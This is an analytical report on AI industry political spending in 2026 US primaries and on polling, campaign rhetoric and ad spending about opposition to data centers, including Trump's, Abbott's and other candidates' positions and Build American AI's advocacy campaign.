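Chris Gober, a lawyer who had worked for Elon Musk's super PAC, ran for an open Republican seat around Austin. American Mission had spent about $747,000 on him by late February, more than on any other congressional candidate in Texas. One of its ads called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". The ad did not mention AI, though it had a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising supporting Gober, and he won the nomination. A share that large could plausibly have changed the result. But almost any Republican group might have used the same message, so his win does not show whether the district's voters wanted lighter rules for AI.

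Jackson, a former congressman and the son of the civil rights leader, was trying to return to the House from a largely working-class district on Chicago's South Side. In January he published an op-ed praising AI as a potential lifesaver for caregivers. Think Big then spent more than $1.4 million on his campaign, nearly twice what American Mission had spent on Gober, but Jackson lost.

The AI and crypto groups' ads in Illinois only occasionally alluded to their industries and mostly promised to fight Trump and defend liberal policies, according to Fortune (2026), so the ads do not support reading Jackson's defeat as a vote against AI. The groups' involvement did become a controversy, which may have lost Jackson some votes. But Think Big's candidate in another Illinois district, Melissa Bean, won on the same day. If opposition to AI money was strong enough to defeat Jackson, it should have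 hurt Bean too, unless voters in the two districts differed a great deal.

### Why the ads were about something else

Gober's ad was typical. NBC News found that the networks' first ads of the year, in Texas and North Carolina, dealt with subjects such as immigration enforcement, Trump and health care and did not mention AI. ArcaMax quotes two later ads from AI-funded super PACs. One in Utah quoted Trump as saying that Representative Celeste Maloy "will never let you down", and one in Oregon described Representative Val Hoyle as "standing up to big pharma".

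The simplest explanation is that the groups chose the subjects that would win their candidates the most votes. AI was a bad subject for Leading the Future in particular. An NBC News poll in March found that 57 percent of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, so an ad praising a candidate as a friend of the industry could easily have backfired.

That doesn't explain why Public First also avoided the subject, since its call for stronger safeguards was closer to public opinion. It probably did so because few people were choosing a candidate based on AI. Voters can dislike AI and still care far more about prices or immigration. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue.

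The primary results therefore don't show what voters think about AI policy. If a Republican wins after a month of ads about loyalty to Trump, the result may show that the ads worked, but not that voters approve of preemption. Likewise, a loss after ads about fighting Trump doesn't show that voters want strict rules. Even in Manhattan, where AI policy did come up, the ads mixed it with Palantir, ICE and Trump's donors, and the winner agreed with Bores on the main AI bill.

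Candidates who made AI an issue in their own campaigns offer a somewhat better test, and two of them ran in Utah on the same day as the New York primary. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, openly attacked AI super PACs and won his state senate primary. Karianne Lisonbee, also a Republican legislator, tried to make her primary against Representative Blake Moore about a huge proposed data center, which Moore declined to oppose, and she lost. Moore had the usual advantages of an incumbent, so Lisonbee's defeat is weak evidence that voters accepted the project. Fiefia's result at least shows that a Republican could attack the industry's political spending and still win a primary.

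## How many Americans opposed data centers in the autumn of 2026?

In most polls from the late summer and autumn of 2026, at least half of Americans opposed having a data center built near them. A more exact figure is hard to give because two polls from the same week of August differ by almost 30 points. Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy and climate, found that 75 percent of registered voters would oppose one near where they live, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Opposition among all adults was 46 percent in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that considers data centers essential to American leadership in AI.

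Press coverage also confused opposition to new data centers anywhere in the country with opposition to nearby ones and with worry about AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers all three, using a poll conducted with The Washington Post and Ipsos. About two-thirds of adults opposed new data centers in the United States, even more opposed them in their own communities, and 57 percent said AI was bad for society.

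### The main polls

Two of the best-known figures come from surveys done before the autumn. The 61 percent opposition reported on 2 September comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), and the interviews ended on 19 July. On 13 May, Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reported Gallup's finding that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area. Gallup had done the survey in early March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), which adds that far fewer respondents opposed a nuclear power plant.

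The table also includes a Pew Research Center survey described by Kennedy (2026) in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*; an Echelon Insights poll summarised by Opinion Today (2026); Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026); and Rasmussen Reports' post-election poll, *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. Public First, the firm that polled for ITIF, is not part of the Public First network.

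| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Early March | Adults | An AI data center in your area | 71% oppose, 27% favour |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in your area | 61% oppose, 14% support, 25% neither |
| Pew | 20 July–9 August | 10,548 adults | Effect of data centers on the environment | 54% mostly bad, 4% mostly good |
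| ITIF and Public First | 8–12 August | 2,007 adults | A new data center in your community | 46% oppose, 26% support |
| Heatmap and Embold Research | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | A new data center near where you live | 75% oppose |
| Echelon Insights | August | Likely voters | A ban on data centers near you | 52% for a ban, 33% against |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | Published 21 October | Adults | New data centers in the United States | About two-thirds oppose |
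| Politico and PF Global | Published in late October | Adults | A data center within three miles of your home | 50% oppose |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published 23 November | Voters | A local data center | 57% oppose |

Much of the difference between polls comes from how pollsters treat people without a firm view. Gallup found 71 percent opposed in March, while Annenberg found 49 percent opposed in February and March. But just 2 percent of Gallup's respondents took no side, compared with about 30 percent of Annenberg's. Among those who took a side, 72 percent were opposed in Gallup's survey and 70 percent in Annenberg's.

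Leaving out respondents who took no side closes only part of the gap in August. More than a quarter of ITIF's respondents took no side, and 64 percent of the rest were opposed. Heatmap's figure, calculated the same way, would be at least 75 percent. Heatmap's pollster reached registered voters by text message, while ITIF's pollster surveyed all adults online, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

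Two other surveys fell between those results. A June survey of 3,200 adults in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, at the University of Virginia, found 65 percent opposed to a data center in their local area. A Decision Desk poll found 69 percent opposed to data centers near their homes, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). The outlier was a poll by the consultancy Milltown Partners, in which 38 percent would support a data center near their home and 34 percent would oppose one, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

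Even in the ITIF survey, with its low figure for opposition, data centers had the least support of the ten kinds of development, well behind warehouses and power plants. When ITIF asked about nearby land with no other viable use, 49 percent preferred to leave it empty and 33 percent preferred a data center.

### Do people object to the building or to AI?

Most Americans didn't support data centers, even ones that wouldn't be next door to them. In April, Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that fewer than four in ten registered voters supported building them nationally. Support was lower still for building them in people's own communities or on property near their homes. In June, Volcovici and Lange of Reuters reported that only one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of construction.

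Few opponents seem to have had any experience of a data center. Only 8 percent of those in Milltown's poll knew of one near their home, though others may live near one without knowing it. Miquel Vila, an analyst at Data Center Watch, said in Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) that these opponents see the buildings as "the embodiment of AI" and that "what they oppose is AI".

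An experiment in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) supports him. Researchers compared reactions to a data center with reactions to a warehouse, a nuclear power plant and a landfill. They concluded that people weighed the pros and cons of the other three facilities, but judged the AI industry as a whole when considering a data center.

Annenberg's results fit this less well. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country fell slightly, from 42 to 39 percent. Only 29 percent of heavy AI users expected it to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. Yet 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data center, almost as many as the 64 percent of non-users.

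Both sets of findings could be right if many people already disliked AI and then, during 2026, came to connect it with data centers, which a county board could reject. But growing worry about AI can't explain the rise in opposition over those months, because Annenberg found no increase in worry.

### How wording changes the answer

Support depends on what the data center is for. In an ITIF survey, 42 percent supported building more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24 percent were opposed. (The 42 percent is a plurality, though ITIF calls it a majority.) For data centers that train AI models, 31 percent were supportive and 33 percent opposed.

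The source of the electricity matters even more. In polling by Blue Rose Research for Climate Power's *AI Data Center Research Brief* (2026), supporters led opponents by 25 points when data centers ran on clean energy but trailed by 16 points when they ran on fossil fuels. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and the research dates from February, before much of the rise in opposition.

A question's introduction could also affect the answers. In June, Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) referred to "massive data centers needed to meet the demand" from AI before asking about a local one. The word "massive" might increase opposition, and "needed" might reduce it.

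Support for a moratorium, a halt on new construction, depends heavily on the alternative offered. In Milltown's poll, 49 percent supported a moratorium and 16 percent opposed it. Heatmap's spring poll found a majority for a nationwide halt. But when ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) made registered voters choose between "clear rules" and a moratorium in July, 57 percent preferred the rules and 23 percent the moratorium. Respondents who wanted both had to pick one. ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, described the rules as including protections against higher bills, but the moratorium only as halting all new construction.

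People were much more willing to accept data centers if companies covered the costs. ARI (2026) found that 78 percent supported making companies pay for the grid upgrades they need. The question gave "passing those costs on to residents" as the alternative, so few people had a reason to say no. The Echelon Insights poll is a better test because its voters initially favoured a local ban by 52 to 33 percent. They switched to allowing data centers when the pollster added conditions about electricity rates, property taxes and other benefits. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, similarly reported in October that companies could weaken support for statewide moratoriums by promising to pay related electricity costs and reduce local environmental damage.

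These answers give the industry some hope, but the questions stipulated that a company would pay, and a real developer would have to persuade residents of that. In ARI's poll, 80 percent agreed that large technology companies had too much power over local communities when negotiating over data centers. People who believe that may not trust a developer's promise to pay.

### Differences between the parties

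Democrats were the most opposed, but Republican opinion varied more from poll to poll.

| Poll | Measure | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | Oppose new ones in their area | 69% | 53% | 54% |
| Heatmap, August | Opponents' lead over supporters | 75 points | 65 points | 43 points |
| Texas Politics Project, August | Oppose local construction in Texas | 75% | 54% | 43% |
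| ABC News, October | Say AI is bad for society | 63% | 58% | 47% |

In Texas, 45 percent of Republicans supported local construction, slightly more than opposed it. Rural Texans, many of whom vote Republican, opposed it by 60 to 25 percent. In Politico's July poll, 53 percent of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Trump voters. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reported that opposition was also growing faster among Democrats.

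It is therefore fair to call the opposition bipartisan, but Republicans were more divided than Democrats. Slightly more Republicans also called AI good for society (51 percent) than bad.

### How fast opposition grew

Four pollsters repeated a question about local data centers, so their trends are more reliable than comparisons between different polls. The December figure comes from Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*.

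| Pollster | Opposed at first | Opposed later | Rise | Average rise per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) | 33 points | 2.8 points |
| Emerson | 42% (December 2025) | 63% (July 2026) | 21 points | 3.0 points |
| Politico | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) | 22 points | 2.4 points |
| Annenberg | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | 12 points | 3.0 points |

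Pollsters' estimates of the level of opposition differ by as much as 25 points, but they have similar estimates of its growth. Opposition grew unevenly. Heatmap's figure rose from 51 percent in February to about 70 percent in May, more than half of the year's increase. In Texas, opposition did not change measurably between June and August.

Most of the new opponents had probably been neutral before. In Emerson's polls, support fell only from 33 to 27 percent, while the neutral or undecided share fell from about 25 to 10 percent. When Build American AI opened its campaign at the end of August, there were therefore fewer people for either side to win over. However, Pew found that many Americans were still unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them.

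### The reasons people gave

Pew Research Center asked twice, in January (*American Trends Panel Wave 185*, 2026) and in the summer, whether data centers were mostly good or bad for several things.

| Share saying "mostly bad" for | January 2026 | July–August 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 points |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
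| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 points |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 points |

Concern about quality of life, a broad category that could include noise and the loss of open land, rose the most. Far fewer people worried about jobs and tax revenue, which helps to explain why the industry talked about jobs in its ads. When Gallup let people answer in their own words, supporters mostly cited economic benefits, while half of the opponents mentioned excessive use of resources, according to a fuller copy of Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026). Concern about AI's environmental impact also grew over the year, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

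Electricity bills may not have been the main reason for the opposition, although politicians talked about them a lot. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, found in April that many people cared more about how data centers might affect life in the community. *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, from the centrist Democratic think tank Third Way, reported that 70 percent of registered voters worried that data centers would raise their bills, but only 48 percent thought a temporary moratorium would lower prices. Third Way found broader support for making technology companies cover their costs.

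#### Do data centers raise electricity bills?

They can, and the best evidence concerns the cost of connecting them to the grid. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, studied seven states served by PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern United States, and identified 130 transmission projects approved in 2024 solely to connect private data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and more than 95 percent of that went into general charges on all retail customers, NationofChange reports. Virginia and Ohio accounted for about three quarters of the total.

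These figures show that other customers paid for part of the industry's expansion, but not how much the average bill rose. Utilities recover the cost of power lines over many years, and data centers pay the general charges too.

The counterargument is that a big new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a bill pays for wires and power plants whose cost hardly depends on how much electricity people use. A data center that pays its full share of these fixed costs leaves less for households to cover. This works best where the grid has spare capacity. Where a utility must build new lines and power plants, the effect on bills depends on who pays for them. In March, technology companies signed voluntary agreements with the Trump administration to build or supply their own power, which would help if the companies kept to them.

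Residents' own bills are weaker evidence. Geoff Doyle of Oneonta, New York, said his bill had risen from $250.13 in October 2025 to $528.57 in July 2026, and blamed data centers. But the bills come from different seasons and do not show how much of the increase was due to data centers rather than fuel prices or his own use.

Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, cites official estimates that data center tax breaks cost Georgia $2.5 billion and Virginia $1.6 billion in a single year. It is unclear how much of that revenue the states really lost, because some companies might not have built there without the tax breaks.

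### Did it matter enough to change votes?

Opponents felt more strongly than supporters. More than six in ten of Heatmap's respondents would strongly oppose a local data center, while 4 percent would strongly support one. In Annenberg's survey, 44 percent were strongly opposed and 16 percent somewhat opposed.

People can feel strongly about an issue without making it a priority, as Blue Rose Research's ranking of AI at 29th of 39 issues suggests. AI ranked 30th of 40 in the firm's February research for Climate Power. Blue Rose had people choose the most important issue from sets of several, whereas people can tell a pollster they oppose a data center without weighing it against other issues. But the ranking covers AI rather than data centers, so a voter angry about a data center's effect on bills might have chosen the cost of living instead.

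By August, the polling firm Cygnal had listed data centers among the forces shaping the midterm electorate, along with turnout, distrust, populism and economic frustration (*What Is a Populist?*, 2026).

In Politico's October poll, 41 percent of respondents said they would be less likely to back a Republican candidate who supported a nearby data center, and 39 percent said the same of a Democrat. Ten months earlier, supporting construction had helped candidates slightly. Forty-seven percent said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, compared with 36 percent for a Republican.

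Such questions tend to exaggerate an issue's effect because they draw attention only to that issue. They also count people who would have voted for the same candidate anyway. 46 percent of Americans did not know where their House candidate stood on data centers, although some may have guessed from the candidate's party. Nearly half named the Republicans as the party most eager to build them, up from 38 percent in January.

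After the election, Rasmussen Reports wrote that opposition to data centers had "a huge impact" on the midterms. Its finding that 57 percent of voters would oppose a local project does not support that claim, because it does not show whether the issue changed anyone's vote.

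## What did Trump and the candidates say about data centers?

President Trump defended data centers throughout the summer of 2026, while candidates in both parties increasingly campaigned against them. On 31 August, the day Build American AI opened its ad campaign, he wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to "end up being backwards and poor". Those that wanted to be rich, "with far lower taxes and jobs all over the place", should welcome them. He added that plenty of other places wanted data centers, and that China "could not be happier" about the opposition (Willis, 2026, *Trump rages that angry towns defying his key priority will wind up*).

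Trump had made the same argument in July, after New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on the largest data centers. *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (Griffing, 2026) reported his reply that the taxes and jobs were "LIQUID GOLD" and would now go to other states. At a White House cryptocurrency event on 19 August, he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a data center. He admitted that they could use "a little public relations help" (ABC News, *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio*, 2026). On 31 October, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) still listed him among the Republicans who defended data centers by pointing to jobs and China.

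In July, Trump wrote that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power", a condition that his August post left out. Many critics of data centers were demanding something close to this.

### Would data centers lower taxes, create jobs and hold off China?

Trump's promise of "far lower taxes" depends on the tax breaks a state has already granted. If a state with a 6 percent sales tax exempts $1 billion of data center equipment, it gives up $60 million. The county may still collect property tax on the building, so local taxes could fall while the state has less money for everything else. Georgia and Virginia together grant billions of dollars of such tax breaks a year, so the promise is unreliable in a state with a generous exemption.

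The claim is more plausible where companies pay full taxes, and several Republicans were moving to limit tax breaks. Ohio Governor Mike DeWine paused new tax exemptions for data centers in May, and Texas Governor Greg Abbott called in June for phasing out incentives. A state that ended its exemption would collect much of the revenue Trump described if the projects stayed, but it might lose some to states that kept their exemptions.

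Trump called the job numbers "enormous". Construction employs many people temporarily, but *Texas welcomed the AI boom* (Pantazi and Geman, 2026) notes that data centers provide fewer permanent jobs than the warehouses and factories that usually earn tax incentives. A town that gives up tax revenue in exchange for jobs would therefore generally do better with a factory, if it can attract one.

The China argument concerns the whole country, while the burdens of a data center fall on the people who live nearby. It also conflicts somewhat with Trump's remark that plenty of other places wanted the buildings. If they did, one town's refusal would only move a project elsewhere and would do little to help China. The argument gets stronger as refusals spread. The United States had more than 4,000 data centers in August and over 3,000 more proposed or in progress, according to *GOP warns AI companies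 that data centers are politically radioactive* (Isenstadt, 2026). Statewide moratoriums, like the one New York had by then, could delay enough of those projects to slow American AI companies.

### The Republican memo on Ohio

Isenstadt's story, published on 19 August, revealed a private memo to leading AI companies from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which runs the party's Senate campaigns. The memo was about Ohio, where Republican senator Jon Husted was defending his seat against Sherrod Brown. The committee wrote, under the headline "Ohio Data Center Risk", that Brown had made data centers the centerpiece of his campaign and that the tactic was working. It called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

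The committee then warned the companies that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country "will not go near the next one". It said the companies had to improve the public's view of data centers by explaining "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want ...".

The committee wanted help, so it had a reason to exaggerate the danger. Its private polling showed a "dead heat", while a Fox News poll from the week before had Brown ahead by eight points. Neither result shows how many votes Husted was losing over data centers. Brown's heavy spending on the subject is better evidence that it mattered, though it shows only what his strategists expected to work.

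Husted was an easy target because he had championed data centers as Ohio's lieutenant governor. Brown's side called him "the face of data centers" and, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), ran ads accusing him of giving corporations more than $2.5 billion in tax breaks and causing electricity bills to spike. In the Senate, Husted introduced a bill meant to make data centers pay for their own power and to keep the cost of new lines off consumers' bills. He told Spectrum News that this was "not really a shift", since he had always wanted the companies to pay local property taxes. As of early September, he had run no ads on the subject.

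### Abbott's turn in Texas

The Senate committee largely treated the backlash as a failure to persuade people. Abbott, who was running for re-election, tried to change the terms for companies building data centers.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott had been a strong supporter of the industry. In November 2025, he joined Google to announce a $40 billion investment in three Texas data center campuses and called the state the "epicenter of AI development". A month later, his aides privately assured technology companies that Texas wanted their projects and would help remove obstacles, according to Raw Story's *MAGA governor’s closed-door Big Tech meeting comes back to haunt him* (2026).

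In June 2026, Texas Governor Abbott asked the legislature to pass sweeping regulations on data centers in its 2027 session (Sentendrey and Ardary, 2026, *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*). He also told regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need. By 1 July, he had endorsed a ban on data centers in rural communities (Hallas, 2026, *Abbott endorses ban on data centers in rural Texas communities*).

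On 3 August Abbott stopped approvals for data centers to connect to the state's grid. *Trump calls Texas' data center opposition a "mistake"* (Goldenstein, 2026) reports that the order requires state agencies to audit each proposed project and find out who owns it, how much power and water it will use, how it will be cooled and whether it receives tax breaks. Abbott said that regulators should refuse a connection to any project that fails the audit. The order is milder than New York's moratorium because a developer that answers the questions and passes the audit can still go ahead.

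Trump objected within days. "I think it's a mistake," he told Punchbowl News, though he also said he was "not taking positions" and that other communities wanted the investment. Abbott's office answered that fewer than 10 percent of data centers had responded to the state's requests for data on power and water, and that the grid operator was tracking an increase of more than 500 percent in peak demand. That figure probably includes many proposed projects that developers will never build.

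OpenAI, Meta, Google and Amazon soon pledged to address concerns about their energy and water use, and Abbott presented the pledges as cooperation, according to Weber (2026), in *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation*. But his language became harsher. On 23 August he told ABC that the companies "dug their own grave" by building so fast and moving into communities without first winning local support.

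Abbott said that data centers must have local approval. But Suzanne Bellsnyder, a Texas journalist, pointed out that state law gives communities no power to approve or reject them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says refusing a data centre is a mistake. Abbott disagrees*). So rural residents who wanted to stop a project still depended on the state.

Electoral pressure is a likely reason for the change, since Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, was already running ads against him on data centers. Strain on the grid could also have led him to act, regardless of his opponent. The two motives are hard to separate because both would have led to much the same policy.

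### Other Republicans

Some Republicans tried to use the issue against Democrats. In January, Tom Tiffany, a congressman from Wisconsin, called data centers "exciting new technology" and voted for a federal bill to speed up their construction. By May he was running for governor and promising to repeal the state tax breaks that attract them, according to *Wisconsin GOP Candidate Is Exploiting the Data Center Backlash* (Baram, 2026). He also linked data centers to wind and solar projects, which he had opposed for years. His ads called his opponent "Data Center David Crowley" and showed a future in which lakes run dry and developers pave over family farms.

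Others went further than Tiffany or Abbott. Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor of Ohio, called for a moratorium, according to *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026). So did Perry Johnson, who lost his primary for governor of Michigan. In the same months, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina said the country needed to build data centers, and her opponent attacked her for it.

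A Republican operative told NPR anonymously that the party was not commenting publicly on data centers because its members disagreed. The most popular answer, the operative said, was that data centers were acceptable if they paid for their own energy. Byron Donalds, the party's nominee for governor of Florida, campaigned on roughly that position and promised a "ratepayer protection plan". Trump set a similar condition in July. He and Abbott therefore disagreed mainly about whether a state should delay projects until it was sure the companies would pay.

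### Democrats from Polis to Hong

Democrats in Congress were, on average, more skeptical of data centers than Republicans. *Newsweek* rated every member's position on data centers from one (a skeptic) to five (a booster). Democrats averaged 1.97 and Republicans 3.64, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The scores rest on the magazine's own judgment of each member's record, but the scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

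Democratic governors, who wanted to attract investment, varied more in their positions. Jared Polis of Colorado supported data centers. But *Executive order paves way for Wyoming data centers* (Merzbach, 2026) reported that Denver and other Colorado counties had paused data center development by early June.

Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania changed his position much as Abbott did. In 2025 he celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in data centers and declared the state "all in on AI". On 18 August 2026 he signed an executive order imposing what he called "strict guardrails" on developers. He was running for re-election that year and was a possible 2028 presidential candidate. Hochul's one-year moratorium in New York was stricter, since it stopped the largest projects whatever their developers offered to pay.

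Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist in Wisconsin's legislature, ran for governor on a similar policy. In July she was the only candidate in the race to propose a one-year moratorium, according to *Francesca Hong's Policy on Data Centers Is Unique* (Schulz, 2026). She lost the Democratic primary in August to Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive.

Washington (2026), in *Francesca Hong’s Loss in Wisconsin is a Win for AI Data Centers*, expected the relief for the industry to be temporary. Hong's defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of data centers, because she differed from Crowley in other ways and he did not run as a defender of data centers. A super PAC supporting Crowley promised that he would stop them "from making your energy bills skyrocket". Spears (2026), in *Data Centers a Hot Issue As Governor’s Race Takes Off*, reported that neither Crowley nor Tiffany supported a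 moratorium. Wisconsin's voters had to choose in November between two candidates who promised to restrain data centers but would let companies keep building them.

Crowley was vulnerable on tax breaks for data centers because Tiffany had promised to repeal them and accused him of refusing to. Elsewhere, Democrats used the same attack against Republicans. In northern Ohio, Representative Marcy Kaptur said in an ad that she would "never give tax breaks for data centers" and that her opponent had approved $2 billion more for them.

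### How much did campaigns spend on data center ads?

The largest total is $173 million, which Otterbein and Thompson took from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political ads. NPR had analysed AdImpact's data for the months up to August, and the firm's *2026 Ad Messaging Snapshot* (2026) gives a narrower count for roughly the same period. The Absecon Group, a public affairs firm, looked only at digital ads. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reported the group's findings on 28 September.

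| Count | Period | Ads included | Total | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otterbein and Thompson | General election, to late October | Ads about data centers from campaigns and outside groups | $173m | Democrats $140m, Republicans $28m, independents $5m |
| NPR | January–August | Ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate | Over $45m | Republicans over $22m, Democrats over $21m |
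| AdImpact | To late August | Broadcast ads with data centers as a main issue | $7.6m | Democrats 73%, Republicans 26% |
| Absecon Group | 2026, to September | Candidates' ads on Meta and Google platforms | $3.26m | By critical campaigns, apparently: 342 Democratic, 236 Republican, 58 other |

These totals overlap, so adding them would count some ads twice. The larger totals also include money spent on other subjects, because AdImpact's reviewers tag each ad with up to three issues. The ad for Crowley, for example, also promised cheaper housing. The $173 million is therefore best read as the cost of ads that used data centers as an argument, often alongside others. It is still more than twice the $79 million that AI super PACs on both sides spent on candidates.

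#### Which side did the ads take?

Almost all attacked data centers or promised to control them. AdImpact described the $173 million as almost entirely negative. Absecon found that 685 of the 717 campaigns took a clear position. Of these, 636 criticised data centers or called for more regulation, and ten defended them. The critics accounted for more than 99 percent of the money.

The parties seem to have spent equally on ads mentioning data centers up to August, but largely because of a Republican feud in Georgia. More than half of the Republican spending went there, and the state's race for governor attracted $12.8 million of these ads. Six of the nine ads in that race attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, using data centers as evidence of his alleged corruption. Jones lost the Republican runoff in June. In the general election, Democrats outspent Republicans by five to one.

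Republican candidates were less reluctant than that ratio suggests. They ran 37 percent of the critical campaigns in Absecon's count, though most campaigns of either party spent less than $500. Absecon's list includes races for county commissions and city councils, whose members may vote directly on a data center. In those races, a few hundred dollars can buy a useful number of online ads. Brown's campaign spent the most, $437,238, or 13 percent of the total.

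#### Where did the ads run?

About $95 million of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data center ads and Republicans spent nothing. This is consistent with the Senate committee's fear that Husted had no good answer, but Republicans may also have preferred to talk about other issues.

The number of existing data centers explains the pattern poorly. Pennsylvania had only 16 in operation, compared with 80 in Ohio, but 273 planned, the third most in the country. Texas had the most planned but ranked fifth in ad spending, with just over $11 million. Competitive elections probably mattered as much as construction, since campaigns advertise most where they think they can change the result.

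Races for governor accounted for about $32 million of the $45 million in NPR's analysis up to August, and Senate races for only about $5.3 million. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NPR that the federal government doesn't really play a role in permitting data centers, while governors were under pressure to slow them. Some state legislative races became expensive too. In one Philadelphia suburb, where residents had fought a planned cluster of data centers, the two sides spent more than $4 million on such ads, split about evenly.

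#### Who ran ads in favour?

Axios asked AdImpact for general-election ads that made an overtly positive case for data centers, and the firm could not identify any. In August it had noted one in Texas, from the Infrastructure Alliance of Texas. That ad linked the industry's growth to Abbott just as he was distancing himself from it.

The industry also paid for ads outside the candidates' campaigns. OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026) traced a set of ads in July to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that had created local-sounding organisations such as Oregon Connects and Connected Ohio. The Oregon ads promised that data centers would pay their own costs "so Oregon families don't". AdImpact probably left ads like these out of its answer because they promoted an industry without supporting or attacking a candidate.

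## What did Build American AI's data center campaign consist of?

Build American AI announced on 31 August 2026 that it would put millions of dollars into a campaign for data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The nonprofit said it had about $50 million on hand, and some reporters treated that balance as the campaign's budget. It has not published how much it spent before the election. Its best-documented ads from that summer were mostly about a national AI law and the race with China rather than data centers.

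### The nonprofit before August

Leading the Future's organisers set up Build American AI in October 2025 to run issue ads while the super PAC focused on elections. Axios reported at the time that the new group seemed ready to target politicians who wanted states to regulate AI.

Build American AI's executive director, Nathan Leamer, had been vice president of public affairs at Zac Moffatt's firm, Targeted Victory. Moore (2026) adds in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, a report for the news site Sludge, that Leamer had advised Ajit Pai, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In 2024 a construction trade group paid Leamer's consulting firm more than $150,000.

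Build American AI had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. By early March it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on Google and Meta ads that asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" by leaving their contact details. It then promoted its list of more than 500,000 names as grassroots support. If nearly all the names came from the ads, each cost about a dollar.

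A name on the list shows little about that person's views. One ad carried the message "Congress must act now", which would appeal equally to people who wanted strict rules and people who wanted light ones. Brad Carson of the rival Public First network called the list "vaporware", meaning software that is announced but never delivered. Build American AI did not address Transformer's questions about the list.

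Such a list can still be useful. Transformer compares it with Stand With Crypto, a Coinbase-created nonprofit that graded candidates and had supporters write to Congress. Politicians then found it harder to treat crypto policy as the concern of a few rich executives.

### The announcement of 31 August

The group planned to spend the money on paid advertising, local organising, research, public education and "earned media" (unpaid press coverage). According to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026), the group would expand the campaign as state legislatures developed bills for their 2027 sessions. Legislatures decide on tax exemptions and can impose moratoriums, so the group would have reason to continue the campaign whoever won in November.

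People in all three of the first states were already arguing about data centers. In Kansas, a possible moratorium had come up in both parties' primaries for governor, Moore reported. Leading the Future had apparently spent $800,000 there to support Ty Masterson, the state senate president, who won the Republican nomination in August, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). OpenAI was planning a huge data center in central Ohio and a $15 billion one in Port Washington, Wisconsin.

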